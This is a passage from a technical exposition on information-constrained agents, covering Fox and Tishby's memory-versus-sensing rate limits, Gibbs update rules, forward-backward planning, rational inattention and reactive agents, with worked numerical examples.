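The total limit matters only when the inputs overlap enough. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, study ways of splitting the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant information, which either source provides, unique information, which only one provides, and synergistic information, which only the combination provides. It follows from their equations that

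I(M, O; M′) − I(M; M′ | O) − I(O; M′ | M) = redundancy − synergy

If both inputs are copies of one fair bit and the new memory stores it, the total is 1 bit and the other two quantities are zero, so the agent can divide the bit between the channels in any proportion. If the inputs are independent fair bits and the new memory records only whether they match, all three quantities equal 1 bit. Each channel then needs a full bit, although the new memory holds only one, and the total limit is slack. In Fox and Tishby's simulation of the two-state example over 30 steps, redundancy always exceeded synergy at the optimum.

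### The best update rule

The agent can't see the world state, so it must judge a new memory state by its expected cost given both inputs:

c̄(m, o, m′) = Σ Pr(w | m, o) c(w, m′), summed over w

Here Pr(w | m, o) is proportional to θ(m, w) σ(o | w). Replacing c with c̄ leaves the average unchanged under any q, and it turns a problem about a hidden state into an ordinary rate-distortion problem about the inputs. Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, use the same substitution to compress a signal that the sender sees only through noise.

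Now put a price on each limit: γ_C on the total, γ_M on memory and γ_S on sensing, with sum γ. As before, each mutual information equals an average divergence from the best default. The total uses a single default q̄(m′). The memory term allows a separate default q̄(m′ | o) for each observation, and the sensing term allows a separate default q̄(m′ | m) for each old memory state. For each pair of inputs, the agent therefore incurs

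Σ q(m′ | m, o) c̄(m, o, m′) + γ_C D(q‖q̄(m′)) + γ_M D(q‖q̄(m′ | o)) + γ_S D(q‖q̄(m′ | m))

and the free energy is the average of this sum over all pairs.

The three divergences can be combined into one. By a classical identity, restated in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026), a weighted sum of divergences from several distributions equals the divergence from their weighted geometric mean, plus a constant. What remains is the single choice of the previous section, with the geometric mean as its default and γ as its price. Its solution is the Gibbs policy

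q(m′ | m, o) = q̄(m′)^(γ_C/γ) × q̄(m′ | o)^(γ_M/γ) × q̄(m′ | m)^(γ_S/γ) × exp(−c̄(m, o, m′)/γ) / Z(m, o)

where Z(m, o) is the normaliser. The factors have the following roles:

- q̄(m′) is how often the agent enters memory state m′ overall. A high price on the total pulls the agent towards its usual memory states, whatever its inputs.
- q̄(m′ | o) is how often it enters m′ after observing o, as an average over old memories. A high price on memory makes the agent act more as if it had only the observation.
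- q̄(m′ | m) is how often it moves from m to m′, as an average over observations. A high price on sensing makes the agent act more as if it had not looked.
- The exponential favours memory states with a low expected cost, and does so more strongly when γ is small.

With two memory states, the rule is easier to read in log odds. The log odds of "left" are the weighted average of its log odds under the three defaults, plus the difference in expected cost ("right" minus "left") divided by γ. Suppose the three weights are equal and the defaults give "left" probabilities of 0.5 overall, 0.8 given the observation and 0.3 given the old memory. The corresponding log odds are 0, 1.386 and −0.847, which average 0.180, or a probability of 0.545. If "left" has an expected cost 0.3 lower than "right" and γ is 0.3, the log odds rise by 1 and the probability becomes 0.765.

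Statisticians use the same geometric mean to merge several experts' forecasts, and call it a logarithmic opinion pool. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) notes that it is the only pooling rule that gives the same result whether forecasts are merged before or after updating on new evidence. Here the three "experts" are the agent's own habits under different amounts of information, and the prices determine their weights.

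### Finding the rule by alternating updates

The formula gives q in terms of the defaults, but the defaults are themselves averages of q. Fox and Tishby extend the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find both:

1. Start with an update rule q that gives every memory state some probability after every pair of inputs.
2. Average q over both inputs, over the old memory alone and over the observation alone to get the three defaults.
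3. Compute a new q from the formula, and return to step 2 until q stops changing.

As with a single input, steps 2 and 3 each solve half of the problem exactly, so the free energy never increases. It is also bounded below, so it converges.

The free energy is jointly convex in q and the defaults, because the expected cost is linear in q and KL divergence is jointly convex in its two distributions. If a smooth convex function has no downhill slope at some point in either q or the defaults, it has none in any direction, so the point is a global minimum. The alternation therefore can't get stuck, as it does in many problems, at a point where neither part can improve alone but changing both together would help. Fox and Tishby use this to prove that the algorithm reaches the lowest possible free energy for the step.

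They also describe the minimising rule as unique for inputs that actually occur. This is true of q when the defaults are fixed, but there can be more than one minimiser when q and the defaults are chosen together. For example, if two memory states always have the same cost, the agent can divide its use between them in any fixed ratio without changing the free energy.

### Which capacities bind

A designer who knows the capacities can look for the lowest external cost that any update rule achieves within them. Fox and Tishby prove in Theorem 2 that this minimum is a continuous and convex function of R_M and R_S, so equal additions to capacity reduce it by smaller and smaller amounts. Suppose we randomly mix the best rules for two different pairs of capacities. The mixture's external cost is the average of the two costs, and each of its information quantities is at most the average of theirs,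 because these quantities are convex in the update rule. The mixture therefore stays within the average capacities, and the best rule for those capacities must do at least as well.

Theorem 2 also relates the slope of this function to the prices. Suppose another nat of memory capacity would lower the cost by 0.2 and another nat of sensing capacity would lower it by 0.5. If synergy exceeds redundancy, the total limit is slack, so γ_M = 0.2 and γ_S = 0.5. If redundancy exceeds synergy, the memory and sensing limits cannot both bind. In this example, the memory limit has a price of zero, so extra memory capacity lowers the cost only by relaxing the total limit, and γ_C = 0.2. Extra sensing capacity relaxes both the total limit and the sensing limit, so γ_S is the remaining 0.3.

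Fox and Tishby conclude from this, in Corollary 3, that only two of the three limits matter at once. The designer could solve the problem three times, leaving out a different limit each time, and the highest of the three minimum costs would be the minimum cost with all three limits in place.

The corollary holds whenever redundancy and synergy differ, but it can fail when they are equal. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) points out that their difference can be zero even when both are present. Suppose the new memory must answer four yes-or-no questions about independent fair bits. One bit is in both inputs, one is only in the old memory, and one is only in the observation. The fourth question is whether two other bits, one in each input, match. Wrong answers cost 1, 2, 2 and 3 respectively, and each channel can carry 1 bit. The best agent stores half a bit about each answer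 and has an expected cost of 0.88, with all three limits binding. Removing any one limit lowers the minimum to 0.83 or less, so even the highest of these three minima underestimates the true one. The algorithm still works here because it allows all three prices to be positive.

### What a memory state stands for

A memory state is only a label, and the agent need not store any probabilities. It is an approximate belief in the sense that being in memory state m′ is evidence about the world. The distribution it stands for is

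b(w | m′) = Σ θ(m, w) σ(o | w) q(m′ | m, o) / Pr(m′), summed over m and o

Fox calls this the objective belief, and distinguishes it from the subjective belief that the agent takes its memory state to represent. When the two agree, he calls the inference policy objectively consistent. The objective belief depends on the whole update rule, so the same memory state can correspond to different objective beliefs under different rules.

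The approximate belief is also the average of the exact beliefs that the agent would have held after each history leading to m′, weighted by how often each history leads there. Fox describes the memory states as the centres of clusters of exact beliefs. If m′ stands for a 0.7 chance of "left", the state is left on 70% of the occasions when the agent is in m′. However, the agent can't tell on which of those occasions an exact reasoner would have been more confident or less.

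Two histories with very different exact beliefs can share a memory state if separating them would reduce the external cost too little. "Approximate" here therefore does not mean that the designer has chosen a distribution close to the exact belief by some general measure of distance.

At the optimum, the action attached to each memory state is the best available action under that state's approximate belief. If another memory state's action were better, the agent could enter that state whenever it would have entered this one. This would lower the external cost without raising any of the three information quantities, since relabelling memory states adds no information about either input. No such improvement is possible at an optimum.

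### The two-state example with a price

In the first step of the two-state example, the sensor is right with probability 0.8 and a wrong answer has a cost of 1. The old memory is useless at this step, so the agent takes no information from it and γ_M has no effect on the optimum. We can therefore set γ_M to zero. The default given the old memory is then the same as the overall default, and only the sum γ = γ_C + γ_S matters.

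Naming the state that the sensor shows has an expected cost of 0.2, and naming the other state, 0.8. By symmetry, the default gives both states equal probability, so the log odds of following the sensor depend only on the difference in cost. At γ = 0.3 they are 0.6/0.3 = 2. The agent therefore contradicts its sensor with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. It names the wrong state with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.272, and its memory holds 0.473 bits about the reading.

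| γ | Probability of contradicting the sensor | Information (bits) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.500 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.062 | 41.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.269 | 0.160 | 36.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.473 | 27.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.018 | 0.870 | 21.1% |
| near 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |

The first 0.16 bits reduce the error by almost 14 percentage points, while going from 0.473 bits to the full bit reduces it by only about 7. At γ = 0.3, the free energy is 0.370, compared with 0.408 for copying the sensor exactly and 0.5 for ignoring it.

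When the memory state is "left", the exact belief in left is 0.8 with probability 0.881 and 0.2 with probability 0.119, so the memory state represents an average belief of 0.728 in left.

These figures agree with the formula that Kipnis and colleagues give for a fair binary signal seen through a sensor with error probability p. Reaching an error rate D takes 1 − h((D − p)/(1 − 2p)) bits, where h(x) is the entropy in bits of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. If the agent could see the state directly, it would need only 1 − h(D) bits, a special case of the result in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026). For an error rate of 27.2%, direct sensing would reduce the requirement from 0.473 bits to 0.156. The agent with the noisy sensor needs more because it can't separate the signal from the noise, so it uses memory to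 store some of each.

A noisy sensor also reduces the benefit of storing information. With the same penalty weight of 0.3 on information, an agent with a perfect sensor would store 0.784 bits and be wrong only 3.4% of the time.

The old memory becomes useful at the next step. Suppose the agent carries over its memory state from the first step, and the whole penalty of 0.3 applies to the total, with γ_M = γ_S = 0. Because the state may have switched, the old memory matches the new state with probability 0.637. The agent now contradicts its sensor with probability 0.076 when the old memory matches the reading and 0.214 when it doesn't. Its error rate falls to 26.8%, and the information it uses falls to 0.462 bits.

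Earlier readings help the limited agent in this task, although they did not help an exact reasoner. The limited agent lacks the capacity to follow the sensor every time, and its memory helps it follow the sensor when the sensor is more likely to be right.

Of the 0.462 bits, at least 0.029 must come through memory and at least 0.414 through sensing. The remaining 0.019 can come through either. The same update rule therefore suits both an agent with 0.029 bits of memory capacity and 0.433 bits of sensing capacity, and an agent with 0.048 bits of memory capacity and 0.414 bits of sensing capacity.

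## Planning memory updates over many steps

The one-step rule takes the old memory as given. Over several steps, each update also determines the memory that the next one starts from, so the designer has to choose the update rules together. Fox and Tishby allow a different inference policy qₜ at each step t, keep the three weights in the free energy fixed, and minimise the average free energy over n steps.

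Storing information lowers the external cost only if later steps keep it and use it. Suppose an agent sees a fair bit at step 1 and nothing at step 2, when it must name the bit and incurs a cost of 1 for a mistake. Let the price be 0.3 per nat, applied entirely to the total information at each step. An agent that stores nothing at step 1 and ignores its memory at step 2 has a free energy of 0.5 over the two steps. Changing either rule alone can't lower this, because storing the bit only adds an information charge if step 2 ignores the memory, and consulting an empty memory gains nothing. But an agent that stores the bit and then copies it makes no mistakes and is charged for 0.693 nats at each step, so its free energy is 0.416. If each step instead flips the bit with probability 0.046, the free energy falls to 0.392.

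Fox describes the same trap for agents that store and act separately. An agent can't act on information it doesn't attend to, and attending to information isn't worthwhile if it doesn't guide any action. The free energy is convex for a single final update but not for the whole sequence, where it can have many local minima.

### Joint beliefs forward, costs backward

The designer needs to know the joint belief θₜ that each update will face. It follows from the previous joint belief and the previous rule:

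θₜ₊₁(m′, w′) = Σ θₜ(m, w) σ(o | w) qₜ(m′ | m, o) p(w′ | w), summed over m, w and o

This forward pass requires no actual observations, only the model and the rules.

The designer also needs to know how much free energy the agent will incur after each situation. Fox and Tishby treat the forward equations as constraints and attach a Lagrange multiplier νₜ(m′, w′) to each one. A Lagrange multiplier measures how fast the objective changes as its constraint shifts. Here, it is the future free energy the agent incurs per unit of probability of carrying memory m′ into the next step when the world is in state w′. This is the cost-to-go, which ordinary planning also computes backward in time.

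At the last step there is no future, so νₙ = 0. For earlier steps,

νₜ₋₁(m, w) = Σ σ(o | w) qₜ(m′ | m, o) [c(w, m′) + k(m, o, m′) + Σ p(w′ | w) νₜ(m′, w′)]

where the outer sum runs over o and m′ and the inner sum over w′. The term k is the information charge from the one-step problem, with each divergence replaced by its log ratio for this particular update.

The best qₜ for given defaults and later costs is the Gibbs policy from the one-step problem, with one change. In place of c(w, m′), it uses

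c(w, m′) + Σ p(w′ | w) νₜ(m′, w′)

A memory state is therefore attractive if it is a good answer now, or if it will be useful later.

In the two-state example, take two steps and a weight of 0.3 on the total information. Under the previous section's rule for step 2, the cost-to-go is 0.330 if the agent enters that step with the correct memory and 0.423 if it enters with the wrong one. The difference is 0.093, but the state may switch between steps, so the expected difference at step 1 is only 0.056. This raises the effective cost of storing the wrong state at step 1 from 1 to 1.056, and lowers the probability that the agent contradicts its sensor from 0.119 to 0.108. Recomputing both steps again changes this probability by less than 0.001.

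### A decision process without chance

The forward equation turns the design problem into a decision process of its own. The state is the joint belief, the action is the choice of an update rule, and the cost is the free energy of that update. Fox and Tishby compare this process with standard POMDP planning, in which the state is the agent's exact belief.

| | Usual process over beliefs | Process over joint beliefs |
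|---|---|---|
| State | distribution over world states | distribution over memory and world states |
| Choice at each step | an action from a finite set | an update rule from a continuous set |
| Next state | random | fixed by the rule |
| Cost of a given plan | linear in the belief | linear part plus KL divergences |
| Lowest cost-to-go | piecewise linear and concave | continuous and concave |

In the usual process, the next belief depends on which observation arrives, so the planner has to prepare an action for every possible belief. The designer of a bounded agent averages over the observations in advance. The starting point and the rules therefore determine a single path of joint beliefs, and the designer needs only one rule per step.

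In a passive problem, the joint belief is also restricted because the agent can't influence how often each world state occurs. Its rules control only how often it holds each memory state when a given world state occurs. With two world states and two memory states, the rules control two numbers.

The drawback is that Fox and Tishby know of no finite way to represent the cost-to-go when the choice of rules is continuous and information is penalized. In the usual process over finitely many steps, a planner can store it as a finite collection of linear functions. Without such a representation, their algorithm improves one path at a time instead of trying to solve the problem for every joint belief.

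### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm has an outer loop:

1. Choose a starting rule for every step.
2. Working forward, compute the joint beliefs that the current rules produce.
3. Working backward from step n to step 1, look for the best rule at each step, given the joint belief there. Do this once with the new rules for the later steps and once with the old rules from the previous round, and keep the combination with the lower free energy.
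4. Return to step 2 until the free energy stops falling.

The search within step 3 is itself a forward-backward loop. For the current qₜ, it computes the later joint beliefs and defaults, computes ν backward to step t, applies the Gibbs formula, and repeats. According to Fox, the computing time grows polynomially with the numbers of world states, memory states and observations.

The comparison in step 3 is necessary because the new rules for later time steps suit the joint beliefs that the old qₜ produced. Once qₜ changes, they may work less well than the old rules. The old rules remain available, so the total never has to rise.

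According to Theorem 5 in the 2012 paper, the free energy falls monotonically to a limit. Once it is within ε of that limit, changing the rule at any one step, with the others fixed, can lower it by at most ε. Fox and Tishby call such a set of rules a local minimum up to ε, but this is weaker than the usual meaning of the term. The agent that neither stores nor uses the fair bit satisfies the condition exactly, although small changes to both steps together would lower the free energy. If each step got the bit right 60% of the time, the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.492. The theorem also does not bound the distance from the best possible plan or the number of rounds.

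Even this guarantee holds only if the inner loop finds the best rule for its step. Fox and Tishby argue that it does, because the free energy is convex in qₜ when everything else is fixed. But the loop also recomputes the defaults at later steps, and the free energy is not jointly convex in qₜ and those defaults.

The fair bit is a counterexample to the claim that no single step can improve. Suppose step 2 copies the memory exactly. A good rule for step 1 then achieves a total of 0.405. But if the inner loop starts from a rule that stores "right" only 5% of the time, "right" is rare at both steps. Its information charge is therefore high at both, and each pass of the loop makes it rarer. The loop ends with an agent that always stores "left", at a total of 0.5. Free energy still falls monotonically, provided that each inner loop starts from the previous round's rule.

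A related method avoids this difficulty. Tottori and Kobayashi (2022), in *Pontryagin's Minimum Principle and Forward-Backward Sweep Method*, also plan over the joint distribution of world state and memory, but they work in continuous time and limit the agent by giving its memory only a few dimensions, with no penalty on information. Changing the rule at one moment leaves the cost-to-go at later moments unchanged, so they can optimise each moment exactly, and they prove that the total cost never rises. With a penalty on mutual information, the later cost-to-go does change, because it includes penalties measured relative to defaults that depend on the joint belief. Even without that complication, Tottori and Kobayashi guarantee only that the policy meets a necessary condition for optimality, which ensures that it is optimal only if a further convexity condition holds.

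The starting point therefore matters. Fox and Tishby recommend solving the problem for a series of penalties on information, from high to low, and starting each run from the previous result. They found that this made the algorithm much faster and led to much better local minima. A likely reason is that when the penalty is very high, the best agent nearly ignores its inputs, so there are few poor solutions where the algorithm can get stuck. As the penalty falls, the agent can then add the most useful information first.

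However, the method can find a rule that uses the inputs only if the starting rule already depends on them slightly. In the fair-bit example, the best agent stores nothing at any information penalty above 0.5. If the designer starts from exactly that rule and lowers the penalty to 0.3, the algorithm leaves the rule unchanged. A slight initial correlation between the bit and the memory is enough to prevent this, because each update at that penalty multiplies a weak correlation by about 1.67.

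### Two simulations

Fox and Tishby first applied the algorithm to the two-state example over 30 steps, with two memory states. They mapped the lowest error rate they could find for each pair of memory and sensing capacities. For a given error rate, an agent with more memory capacity needs less sensing capacity.

An exact agent in this task names the latest reading, so no amount of memory can bring the error rate below 20%. Past readings never produce a prediction strong enough to override the latest one. Even when the belief in left is at its limit of 0.925, the predicted probability of left at the next step is only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.925 = 0.755. The sensor is correct with probability 0.8, so a single "right" reading outweighs that prediction.

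Memory in this simulation only substitutes for scarce sensing. To reach the 20% error floor, the agent has to copy every reading. This takes at least 0.966 bits of sensing per step, so memory can supply at most 0.034 bits. Memory can replace more sensing when the error rate is further above the floor. In the previous section's example, an agent with 0.414 bits of sensing and 0.048 bits of memory had an error rate of 26.8% at the second step. Without memory, it would need 0.490 bits of sensing to do as well.

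Memory would matter more if the state switched with a probability below 0.16. A long run of matching readings could then outweigh one contrary reading, and even an agent with perfect sensing would benefit from remembering.

The other simulation is a betting problem in which the past matters more. Three horses run ten races. Each horse has a fitness of 1, 2 or 3 and wins with probability proportional to the exponential of its fitness. If the horses have fitnesses 3, 2 and 1, their chances of winning are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Between races, each horse's fitness may rise by one with probability 0.1 or fall by one with probability 0.1, as long as it stays between 1 and 3.

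The agent never observes fitness directly. Before each race, two horses chosen at random run a side race, and the agent learns which won. Its memory state is a presumed fitness for each horse, which makes 27 memory states. The agent divides its wealth among the horses in proportion to the exponentials of their presumed fitnesses. Each bet pays double or nothing, and the expected logarithm of the return determines the external cost. A side race provides no direct evidence about the third horse, and the better of two horses one grade apart wins only 73% of the time, so an agent with a good memory can have information that the latest observation doesn't contain.

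Over many steps, the plot of cost against capacity is not convex, so additional capacity doesn't always bring the diminishing returns guaranteed in a single update. The cause could be the problem itself or runs that ended in poor local minima, and Fox and Tishby do not distinguish between the two.

The paper also doesn't compare its algorithm with any other. Existing planners already limited the agent to a fixed number of memory states or to a selected set of beliefs, and the paper leaves a comparison with them for future work. The simulations show that a designer can compute a trade-off between memory and sensing, but not that this algorithm finds better agents than other algorithms do.

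### When remembering is free

Much of the difficulty disappears if only acquiring information is penalized. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) studies an economic agent that perfectly recalls everything it has learned. In each period, the agent can choose any signal about present and past states, with a penalty of γ per nat, and then acts. In Fox and Tishby's terms, only γ_S is positive, memory is unlimited, and no fixed noisy sensor limits what the agent can observe.

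With costs in place of their utilities, and leaving out any free feedback, the optimal probability of action a is

π(a | h, past actions) = π̄(a | past actions) exp(−[c(h, a) + V(h, a)]/γ) / Z

Here h is the history of states so far, V is the expected discounted free energy of later periods, and π̄ is how often the agent takes action a after the given past actions, averaged over the states. Without the factor π̄, this is dynamic logit, a standard model that economists fit to sequences of choices. Steiner and colleagues call the extra factor a predisposition. It acts like a penalty of −γ ln π̄ on unusual actions, although the agent's preferences include no such penalty.

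An economist who fits dynamic logit to this agent's choices would describe them well but could mispredict how the agent would respond if conditions changed. One example is a bus company that decides when to replace engines. If engines become more expensive, the company replaces fewer of them, and its predisposition to replace falls too. Demand for engines then drops further than it would if the apparent switching cost were fixed.

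Free memory simplifies planning because the agent never needs to acquire information before it uses it. Mutual information adds up over successive signals, so acquiring two pieces separately incurs the same total penalty as acquiring them together, and waiting never increases the penalty. This would fail if the penalty were a nonlinear function of mutual information. The agent therefore needs only one signal for each action. The trap in the fair-bit example cannot arise, since the agent can acquire information about the bit at step 2.

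Steiner and colleagues then show that the agent's problem is equivalent to one in which it sees the state and is penalized for departing from a default policy it chose in advance. The designer can treat the cost-to-go as a fixed function of past states and actions, and ignore how changing the current rule would alter later beliefs. If every decision is optimal in this sense, and the agent uses every action with positive probability at each decision, the whole plan is optimal. An appendix extends the result to plans that leave some actions unused. Miao and Xing (2023), in *Dynamic discrete choice under rational inattention*, later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a wider class of information costs, along with an efficient algorithm.

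An example in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund, 2017) shows how forgetting brings back the local minima. The agent sees one of two states and incurs a cost of 1 if its action doesn't match the state. Its action then becomes the next state. There are two steps, each nat of information adds 1 to the free energy, and the agent forgets its first action. The paper finds two local minima and a saddle point, and its forward-backward algorithm can stop at any of the three. At each minimum, the agent repeats one action whatever it sees, for a total free energy of 0.5. If remembering the first action added nothing to the free energy, the agent would already know the second state, and the total could fall to 0.380.

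Memory that carries no penalty also changes how much an agent should learn. In the earlier example, two states switch with probability 0.2, the information penalty is 0.3, and the agent can inspect the state directly. Without memory, the agent acquires 0.784 bits per step and makes mistakes 3.4% of the time. With penalty-free memory, and equal weight on present and future penalties, it acquires 0.623 bits per step and makes mistakes 1.6% of the time. The agent needs less new information because it already knows something about the state, and a more accurate signal is worth acquiring because the agent can use the information again.

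In this problem the agent ends up using very little of its unlimited memory. Steiner and colleagues prove that, as long as the agent keeps using both actions, its long-run choices depend only on the current state and its previous action, so the previous action serves as a memory state.

If the state changes rarely enough, the agent may stop checking it. In a two-period version where each correct choice adds 1 to the agent's payoff and each nat of information subtracts 1, the agent never changes its action if the switching probability is below about 0.16. (The similar threshold for the noisy sensor is a coincidence.) With a switching probability of 0.1, the agent is right 85.8% of the time in the first period and 78.7% in the second, because it gathers all its information at the start, when it can use it for both choices. The same agent would change its action half the time if the two states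 were independent, so its persistence doesn't show a preference for the status quo, although an observer might mistake it for one.

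## When actions change the world

In a passive problem, an agent's rules affect only what it remembers. If its actions also change the world, they affect which states it will face and therefore how much it will need to observe later. For example, someone who always parks in the same place doesn't need to search for the car.

### Attention to a visible state

The simplest case is an agent that could see the whole state but incurs a charge for each nat of information it uses. In state w it picks action a with probability π(a | w), incurs the cost c(w, a) and moves to state w′ with probability p(w′ | w, a). With a default policy π₀(a) and a price γ, its expected free energy from state w onwards is

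F(w) = Σ π(a | w) [c(w, a) + γ ln(π(a | w)/π₀(a)) + Σ p(w′ | w, a) F(w′)]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is the Bellman equation of ordinary planning with an information charge at each step. Write Q(w, a) for the cost of an action plus the expected free energy that follows it. Each state then poses a single choice of the familiar kind. The best policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(−Q(w, a)/γ), and F(w) = −γ ln Z(w), where Z(w) is the normaliser.

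In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani derive a recursion of this kind and try it in a small maze, where each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a target. When the method puts a high weight on reducing information, the agent moves almost at random and takes a long time to arrive. Its routes become shorter as the weight falls. As the weight approaches zero, the method selects the policy that needs the least information among those with the lowest expected cost.

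Tishby and Polani's information penalty has a second part, omitted from the equation above, that measures how far the distribution of the next state departs from a uniform one. In a world of N states, an action whose outcome is certain adds ln N nats, and an action that scatters the agent evenly over all states adds nothing. Tishby and Polani include this part to measure the information that the agent and its environment process together. It is less suitable for modeling limited attention, because it gives the agent a reason to prefer unpredictable actions even though the environment's response uses none of the agent's capacity.

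### Why the default matters

With a fixed default, planning needs only a backward pass, because F(w) depends on what can happen after state w, not on how the agent got there. The planner can therefore start from a guess for F and recompute it until it converges.

An optimised default also needs a forward pass. The best default is the agent's average policy, π̄(a) = Σ p̄(w) π(a | w), where p̄(w) is the share of time that the agent spends in state w, which depends on its earlier actions. The penalty for an action in one state therefore depends on how often the agent visits every other state and what it does there. Tanaka and colleagues use this difference to explain why their problem, which has no preset default, is not convex, whereas KL control is much easier to solve.

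Their two-step example from the previous section, in which the agent tries to match the state and its action becomes the next state, shows the effect. If the default is fixed at one half for each action, a single backward pass finds the only solution. The agent matches the state with probability 0.731 at each step, and its total free energy is 0.760. If the default can change, this policy becomes the saddle point between two minima, each with a total free energy of 0.5. At each minimum, the agent always takes the same action, which makes the second state certain, so the agent can match it without observing it. The external cost is also lower, at 0.5 instead of 0.538.

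In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, Van Dijk and Polani (2011) study how an agent's choice now can reduce the information it must process later without worsening its performance.

A planner can avoid the forward pass by assuming a distribution over states. Tishby and Polani average the policy as if the agent visited all states equally often. They report that their iterations converged to a single policy at every finite β but leave the proof for later. Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, also hold the state distribution fixed when they optimise the default. They apply the method to a path planner that can switch between a fine and a coarse map of a 4 × 4 grid.

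This shortcut changes which actions the agent is penalized for. An action the agent takes at every point on its usual route still counts as unusual if it is rare in the rest of the maze. A default shared by all states can also give probability to actions that are unavailable in some of them. Larsson and colleagues use an extra penalty to prevent this.

Another argument for penalising departures from a default is that the costs themselves may be wrong. According to the talk *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting random policies are robust to uncertainty about rewards. The argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a policy can do in general than it did on a sample. These bounds are tighter when the policy stays close to a reference policy. Standard versions require the planner to choose the reference before seeing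 the sample, so they support a fixed default more directly than one fitted to the same data.

### Reactive agents

Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, return to hidden states, but here actions change those states and the agent has no memory. They call an agent reactive if it chooses each action from the latest observation alone, and retentive if it updates a memory state. A reactive agent minimises the long-run average of its external cost plus γ I(O;A), a penalty on the information its action carries about its observation.

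At an optimum with a steady policy, four conditions hold together:

- The state distribution p̄(w) reproduces itself when the agent follows its policy.
- The default π̄(a) is the policy averaged over how often each observation occurs.
- The relative cost-to-go ν(w) equals the expected cost and information charge now, plus the expected ν of the next state, minus the average free energy per step.
- The policy π(a | o) is proportional to π̄(a) exp(−d(o, a)/γ).

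Here d(o, a) is the expected value of c(w, a) + Σ p(w′ | w, a) ν(w′) under the belief b(w | o). The agent has no evidence besides o, so this belief is proportional to p̄(w) σ(o | w).

A fixed default would not remove the forward pass in this case, because what an observation implies about the state depends on how often the agent is in each one, and therefore on its policy. A noisy reading of "right end" is more likely to be correct if a robot spends most of its time there.

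The conditions also provide an algorithm. Each round computes the default, then ν, then updates the state distribution and the policy forward through time. The rounds continue until the distribution and policy settle or cycle. Fox and Tishby found good solutions this way, but this simple schedule doesn't guarantee that each round improves on the last. The problem is far from convex. As γ approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic, and finding the best deterministic reactive policy is in some cases NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

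A reactive agent, which chooses each action from its current observation alone, can need randomness even when nothing limits how much information it can process. Suppose two rooms look the same, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that always tries the same side never leaves one of the rooms, while an agent that tosses a coin before each attempt leaves either room after two attempts on average. Common planning methods that randomize actions often use the Gibbs formula with a uniform default. Fox and Tishby replace that default with the agent's own average policy.

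### Treating memory as part of the world

The restriction to reactive agents is less severe than it looks. Fox and Tishby show that any retentive agent is a reactive agent in a larger world, whose state is the pair of memory state and original world state. They split each time step in two:

1. The agent observes its old memory m and the new observation o, and its "action" is to write a new memory state m′. The original world doesn't move.
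2. The agent observes only m′ and takes an action a, and the world moves according to p(w′ | w, a).

Reading memory is now a form of sensing, and writing to it is a form of action. The forward pass over the larger world computes the same joint belief over memory and world state that a designer tracks in the passive problem. The agent must write to memory in the first half-step and act on the original world in the second. The rules of the larger world therefore change between half-steps, and each half-step has a penalty for the wrong kind of action.

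Fox also gives a single-step version, in which the agent reads m and o and chooses m′ and a together. This requires a rule over all pairs of memory states and actions, or 108 pairs for 27 memory states and 4 actions. The split version has 27 choices in one half-step and 4 in the other. In the single-step version, the action can also depend on the observation directly, rather than only through the new memory. If this matters, Fox includes the chosen action in the memory state.

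The reduction extends the theory of reactive agents to agents with memory, but it doesn't make planning easier. A world of 4 states becomes one of 108 when the agent has 27 memory states, and an agent that stored exact beliefs would again face exponential growth. The basic reduction also applies the same information penalty to everything the agent reads, so it loses the separate penalties for memory and sensing.

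### The clock example

Even if the world's rules never change, the best reactive policy may change over time. Fox and Tishby give an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, each of which sets the next state. The observation is the same in both states, so it is useless. The agent earns 1 each time it switches states, which is equivalent to a cost of 1 for each step it stays.

A reactive agent with a steady policy can do no better than toss a coin, so it switches half the time. A retentive agent can remember its last action and always do the opposite, which takes 1 bit of information per step. A reactive agent with a clock can also switch every time, by choosing right at even steps and left at odd steps. This agent ignores its observations, but its actions depend on the time, so Fox and Tishby treat the clock as another observation and count the mutual information between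 the clock and the action as information the agent uses.

Let the agent choose right with probability (1 + m)/2 at even steps and (1 − m)/2 at odd steps. Then m = 0 is a coin toss and m = 1 is strict alternation. The current state is the last action, so the agent switches with probability (1 + m²)/2.

At an even step, choosing right has two advantages over choosing left. The last action was probably left, so choosing right makes a switch more likely now, with probability (1 + m)/2 instead of (1 − m)/2, a difference of m. Choosing right also makes a switch more likely at the next step, when the agent will probably choose left. That difference is also m, so the total advantage is 2m.

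Over the whole cycle, both actions are equally common, so the default favours neither, and the Gibbs rule sets the log odds of right to 2βm. By the definition of m, these log odds are also ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)). Setting the two equal gives

m = tanh(βm)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function with a slope of 1 at zero that levels off at −1 and 1. If β is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0. If β is greater than 1, there are also two nonzero solutions, m and −m, which differ only in which action goes with the even steps.

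| β | Strength of alternation m | Steps with a switch | Information (bits) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1.1 | 0.503 | 63% | 0.19 | 0.494 |
| 1.5 | 0.859 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.423 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 96% | 0.85 | 0.337 |

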